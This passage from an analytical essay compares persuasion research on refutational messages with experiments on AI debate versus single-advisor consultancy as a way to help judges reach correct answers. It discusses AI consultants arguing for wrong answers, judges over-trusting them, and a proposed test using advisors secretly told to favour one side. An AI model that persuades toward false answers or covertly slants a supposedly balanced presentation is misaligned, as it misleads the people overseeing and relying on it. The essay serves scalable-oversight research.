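| This is true even when the consultant is wrong | Untested |
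| Debate helps because speakers answer each other's objections | Partly supported: objections help, but replies have added little |
| Opposed audiences respond better when they hear both sides | Contradicted, if a debate counts as hearing both sides |
| The audience's education makes little difference | Untested |
| Answering objections makes a speaker more credible | Untested |

No consultancy experiment has randomly assigned some consultants to refute objections and others to ignore them. O'Keefe's average suggests that refuting objections would win over a few more judges, and his analysis doesn't limit this to speakers who are right. The air-conditioning session shows that a refutation can work for a false answer, but one transcript can't show how often it does, or whether the judge would have changed sides anyway.

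If refuting objections helped right and wrong consultants equally, average accuracy would not change. For example, if it won over another 5% of the judges in each row of the earlier table, accuracy would rise from 83.9% to 88.9% with right consultants and fall from 37.4% to 32.4% with wrong ones. Refuting objections would improve average accuracy only if true answers were easier to defend against objections than false ones. That is quite plausible, but it is the assumption behind debate, not a finding of message research.

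### How much of debate's advantage comes from refutation

Some evidence comes from a comparison in which the speakers don't respond to each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* includes a procedure called "ensembled consultancy", in which the judge considers a consultant for each answer separately and the researchers average the two verdicts. Suppose the judge is 90% sure of the right answer after hearing the right consultant, and 80% sure of the wrong answer after hearing the wrong one, which leaves 20% for the right answer. One verdict is right and the other is wrong, but their average gives the right answer a probability of (90% + 20%)/2 = 55%, so the judge's excessive trust in whoever is speaking cancels out.

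Across all stages of training, the AI judge was right 68% of the time with one consultant, 72% with the ensemble, 75% when it read both consultants together, and 77% with debate. Seeing a case for each answer therefore accounts for about 7 of the 9 percentage points between one consultant and debate, and the exchange between debaters for at most about 2.

Elasky and colleagues got a different result on programming problems, where a second consultant did not provide the benefit that a critic did. The two results may be compatible, because their second consultant proposed its own solution and did not have to oppose the first. Both consultants could therefore make the same mistake, whereas the self-play experiment always gave the judge a case for the right answer.

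In Elasky and colleagues' successful pairs of models, judges reached the same verdict in 94–99% of cases whether or not the speakers then replied to each other. With a critic, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often than in consultancy, and rejected right solutions about as often.

This nearly reverses the practical advice from message research, which is that an advocate should avoid leaving an objection unanswered because it gives the audience a reason to disagree. Someone checking the advocate's answer benefits from that reason if the answer is wrong. The negative average effect of nonrefutational messages correctly suggests that unanswered objections weaken a case. But the critic was useful because its objections weakened wrong answers more than right ones, and the average doesn't show whether that will happen.

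### Prior attitude and education

The old advice was to present both sides to opponents and only one side to supporters. In consultancy, a judge is a supporter if their first answer matches the consultant's and an opponent if it doesn't. In a debate, every judge is a supporter of one debater and an opponent of the other, but we can still apply the advice to one debater at a time. The table shows how many judges ended up with the right answer, using Rahman and colleagues' figures.

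| Judge's first answer | Consultant with right answer | Debate | Consultant with wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 90% | 85% | 49% |
| Wrong | 75% | 45% | 19% |

Judges who start out wrong are the opposed audience for the speaker defending the right answer, so under the old rule they should respond better to hearing both sides. Instead, 75% of them accepted the right answer from a lone consultant, compared with 45% after a debate, a statistically significant gap of 30 points. For judges who already agreed, the lone consultant's 5-point advantage is in the predicted direction but is not statistically significant.

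The rule fails here because a two-sided speaker mentions the audience's objections in order to overcome them, while an opponent in a debate wants those objections to succeed. The result is evidence against treating a debate as a very thorough two-sided message, but it is only weak evidence about whether a consultant should acknowledge an opposed judge's reasons.

It is still unclear whether O'Keefe's later conclusion that prior attitude makes little difference holds for AI debate, because neither experiment on judges' prior beliefs settled whether those beliefs change how much debate helps.

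Education is also untested, but in a related result, Khan and colleagues found that human judges differed less from one another in accuracy when they judged debates than when they judged consultancies. We would expect this if an opponent supplies the questions that only some judges would think to ask. Their judges also went wrong for much the same reasons as those of Michael and colleagues. In consultancy, the judges failed to extract key evidence, and in debate, the honest debater argued poorly.

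If debate reduces the advantage of knowledgeable or skilled judges, schooling should matter less in debate than in consultancy. But some of the extra spread in judges' scores in consultancy may be an artefact of how they were calculated. Khan and colleagues scored each judge by taking the equally weighted average of their accuracy with right consultants and with wrong ones. Random assignment spread the two kinds of session unevenly across judges, and a score based on few sessions of one kind varies more by chance, even if all the judges are equally skilled.

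### Credibility

O'Keefe found that speakers outside advertising seemed more credible when they refuted objections. This remains untested for AI advisors, because neither experiment on judges' prior beliefs measured the speakers' credibility.

Judges seem to trust a lone advisor too readily. Some of Khan and colleagues' judges accepted a consultant's wrong answer even though the consultant had offered no plausible evidence. AI judges can have the same weakness. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports that, before retraining, its judge agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time.

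Debate partly protects against this kind of trust, even if the debaters are no more credible than a consultant, because a judge cannot agree with both speakers. Message research is about what makes one source more believable, so it does not estimate how much a judge gains from having to choose between two equally fluent ones.

### Two similar effect sizes

Refutation's average effect on agreement with a speaker is r = .08. Debate's lead over consultancy in the COVID-19 experiment (70.1% against 60.0%) converts to an r of about .11, but that is an effect on agreement with the facts, so the two figures don't show that debate is a slightly stronger version of refutation.

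To compare the message research with the debate results, we would have to express the effect of refutation as a change in accuracy. An r of .08 for agreement is also an r of .08 for accuracy when the speaker is right, but −.08 when the speaker is wrong. For a consultant who is right half the time, the expected effect on accuracy is zero, unless refutation is more persuasive for true answers.

The .11 also depends on the experimenters' choice to have the consultant be wrong half the time. Under the assumptions of the break-even calculation, it would be zero against a consultant who is right 70% of the time and about −.07 against one who is right 84% of the time. Refutation's .08 doesn't depend on such a choice, because persuasion researchers aren't concerned with whether the speaker is right.

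Finally, a small r for debate over consultancy does not mean that the consultants had little influence. O'Keefe and Hoeken make the same point about comparisons between messages. The consultants won over a net of nearly a quarter of judges.

### Does debate make judges scrutinise arguments more closely?

The best case for using message research starts from *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*, which reports that strong arguments gain a larger advantage over weak ones when people think harder about a message. A debate may make judges think harder because it raises objections and gives them two cases to compare. If true answers usually have better arguments behind them, thinking harder should make judges more accurate.

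A simple model shows how much this could matter. Let *d* be the advantage in argument quality of the right answer, and *s* the amount of scrutiny. Suppose the odds of a correct verdict are

(chance of being right) / (chance of being wrong) = e^(*s* × *d*).

Doubling the scrutiny then squares the judge's odds of being right. A judge with a 60% chance of being right has odds of 1.5, and squaring them gives 2.25, or a 69% chance. That increase is close to the difference between consultancy and debate in the COVID-19 experiment, but the match proves nothing because the doubling is an invented figure.

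In the model, debate could also make the judge less accurate. If the wrong answer has the better arguments and the judge has a 40% chance of being right, doubling the scrutiny lowers that chance to 31%. Debate would then help on some questions and hurt on others, and its average effect would depend on the mix of questions.

Each step of the argument is open to doubt. Persuasion researchers have mostly increased scrutiny by making a topic more relevant to the audience. Adding a second speaker may not increase scrutiny, and in Elasky and colleagues' unsuccessful pairs, judges did less checking of their own once a critic joined.

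Researchers also define "strong arguments" differently. O'Keefe describes them as having good evidence and sound reasoning, but acknowledges that quality is complicated to define in this research. Petty and Cacioppo called arguments strong if people who thought about them had mostly favourable thoughts. By that definition, a false but convincing argument is strong, and more scrutiny of the usual kind would make it more persuasive.

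In one of Carro and colleagues' tests, three copies of the same AI model discussed a debate they had read. Outnumbered judges who had been assigned the right belief gave up the right answer 26% of the time, while those assigned the wrong belief adopted the right answer only 18% of the time. This is tentative evidence that the wrong answer can be more persuasive, because the pattern reversed when the panel contained different models, and the gap in the three-judge panels was not significant once the analysis took confidence into account.

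Human judges may also respond to features of an argument unrelated to its quality. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment in which about 400 people each judge one AI debate. In some debates, one side benefits from a bias, such as being impressed by jargon or length, overlooking fallacies, or anchoring on a claim or figure. The hypothesis is that judges will shift toward that side. If they do, hearing from an opponent is not enough to make people judge the arguments on their merits.

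The scrutiny argument is easier to defend if the opponent, rather than the judge, does the scrutinizing. The judge may think no harder than before, but the opponent has a reason to find mistakes and has examined the case and pointed them out. The training results fit this idea. As models learned to win debates, they quoted 96% more words from the story under debate. Consultants, the models that learned to persuade without an opponent, quoted 70% fewer, although that drop was barely significant. Debaters' win rates with one AI judge also predicted their win rates with another almost perfectly (a correlation of .98), while the correlation for consultants was .51. Facing an opponent seems to have taught debaters arguments that work more generally, while consultants partly learned what worked on one judge.

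### An experiment that would test the comparison

To test how much message research can predict, an experiment would need to show the message types from that research and a debate to the same kind of judge, and four conditions would be enough.

| Condition | What the judge receives | Who chooses the objections |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided advisor | Reasons for one assigned answer | Nobody |
| Refuting advisor | Reasons for one assigned answer, plus objections and replies | The advisor |
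| Balanced advisor | The case for each answer, with no recommendation | The advisor |
| Debate | The case for each answer, with attacks and replies | The opponent |

The same AI model would play every role, with the same sources and total word count. The one-sided advisor would use its spare words for more supporting evidence, so that the refuting advisor did not win simply by saying more. Each of these two advisors would defend the right answer half the time. Researchers would randomly assign each judge to one condition and one question, and ask beforehand about the judge's answer, confidence, education and any objections they already knew. Judges would rate the speakers' honesty and competence before learning which answer was right.

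Message research predicts that the refuting advisor will win more agreement than the one-sided advisor. If the cancellation argument is right, accuracy will hardly change unless refutation helps advisors who are right more than those who are wrong. Comparing the balanced advisor with the debate would show what competition adds beyond letting the judge see both cases.

The experiment would need about 1,200 people to detect an r of .08 with 80% power. Testing for the effect separately with right and wrong advisors would take about 2,400, and showing that the effect differs between them would take more. Comparing debate with the balanced advisor would take about 700 additional people to detect a 10-point difference in accuracy, and far more to detect a 2-point difference, which is roughly what the exchange added in the self-play experiment.

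Nobody appears to have run this four-way comparison. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* comes closest in design, but it used AI judges and had no refuting or balanced advisor. In newer work, Elasky and colleagues varied the number of speakers and removed the replies, also with AI judges. Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues used human judges but compared debate only with ordinary consultancy. The 2026 experiment on health corrections compared one-sided and refutational messages attributed to an AI chatbot, but every correction was true and there was no debate.

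One experiment bears on the balanced advisor. Carro and colleagues describe 2024 work by Shi and colleagues in which a debate among several AI personas changed people's beliefs no more than a conventional presentation of search results did. The debate offered some protection to people with a strong tendency toward confirmation bias. But people can change their beliefs without becoming more accurate, so this result doesn't show which format would have helped them reach the right answer.

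A balanced advisor might do as well as a debate and cost less to run, but only if it presents both sides fairly. An AI system that favoured a false answer could present a weak case for the true one, with no opponent to strengthen it. The experiment should therefore include some supposedly balanced advisors that are secretly instructed to favour one answer, and measure how often judges notice.
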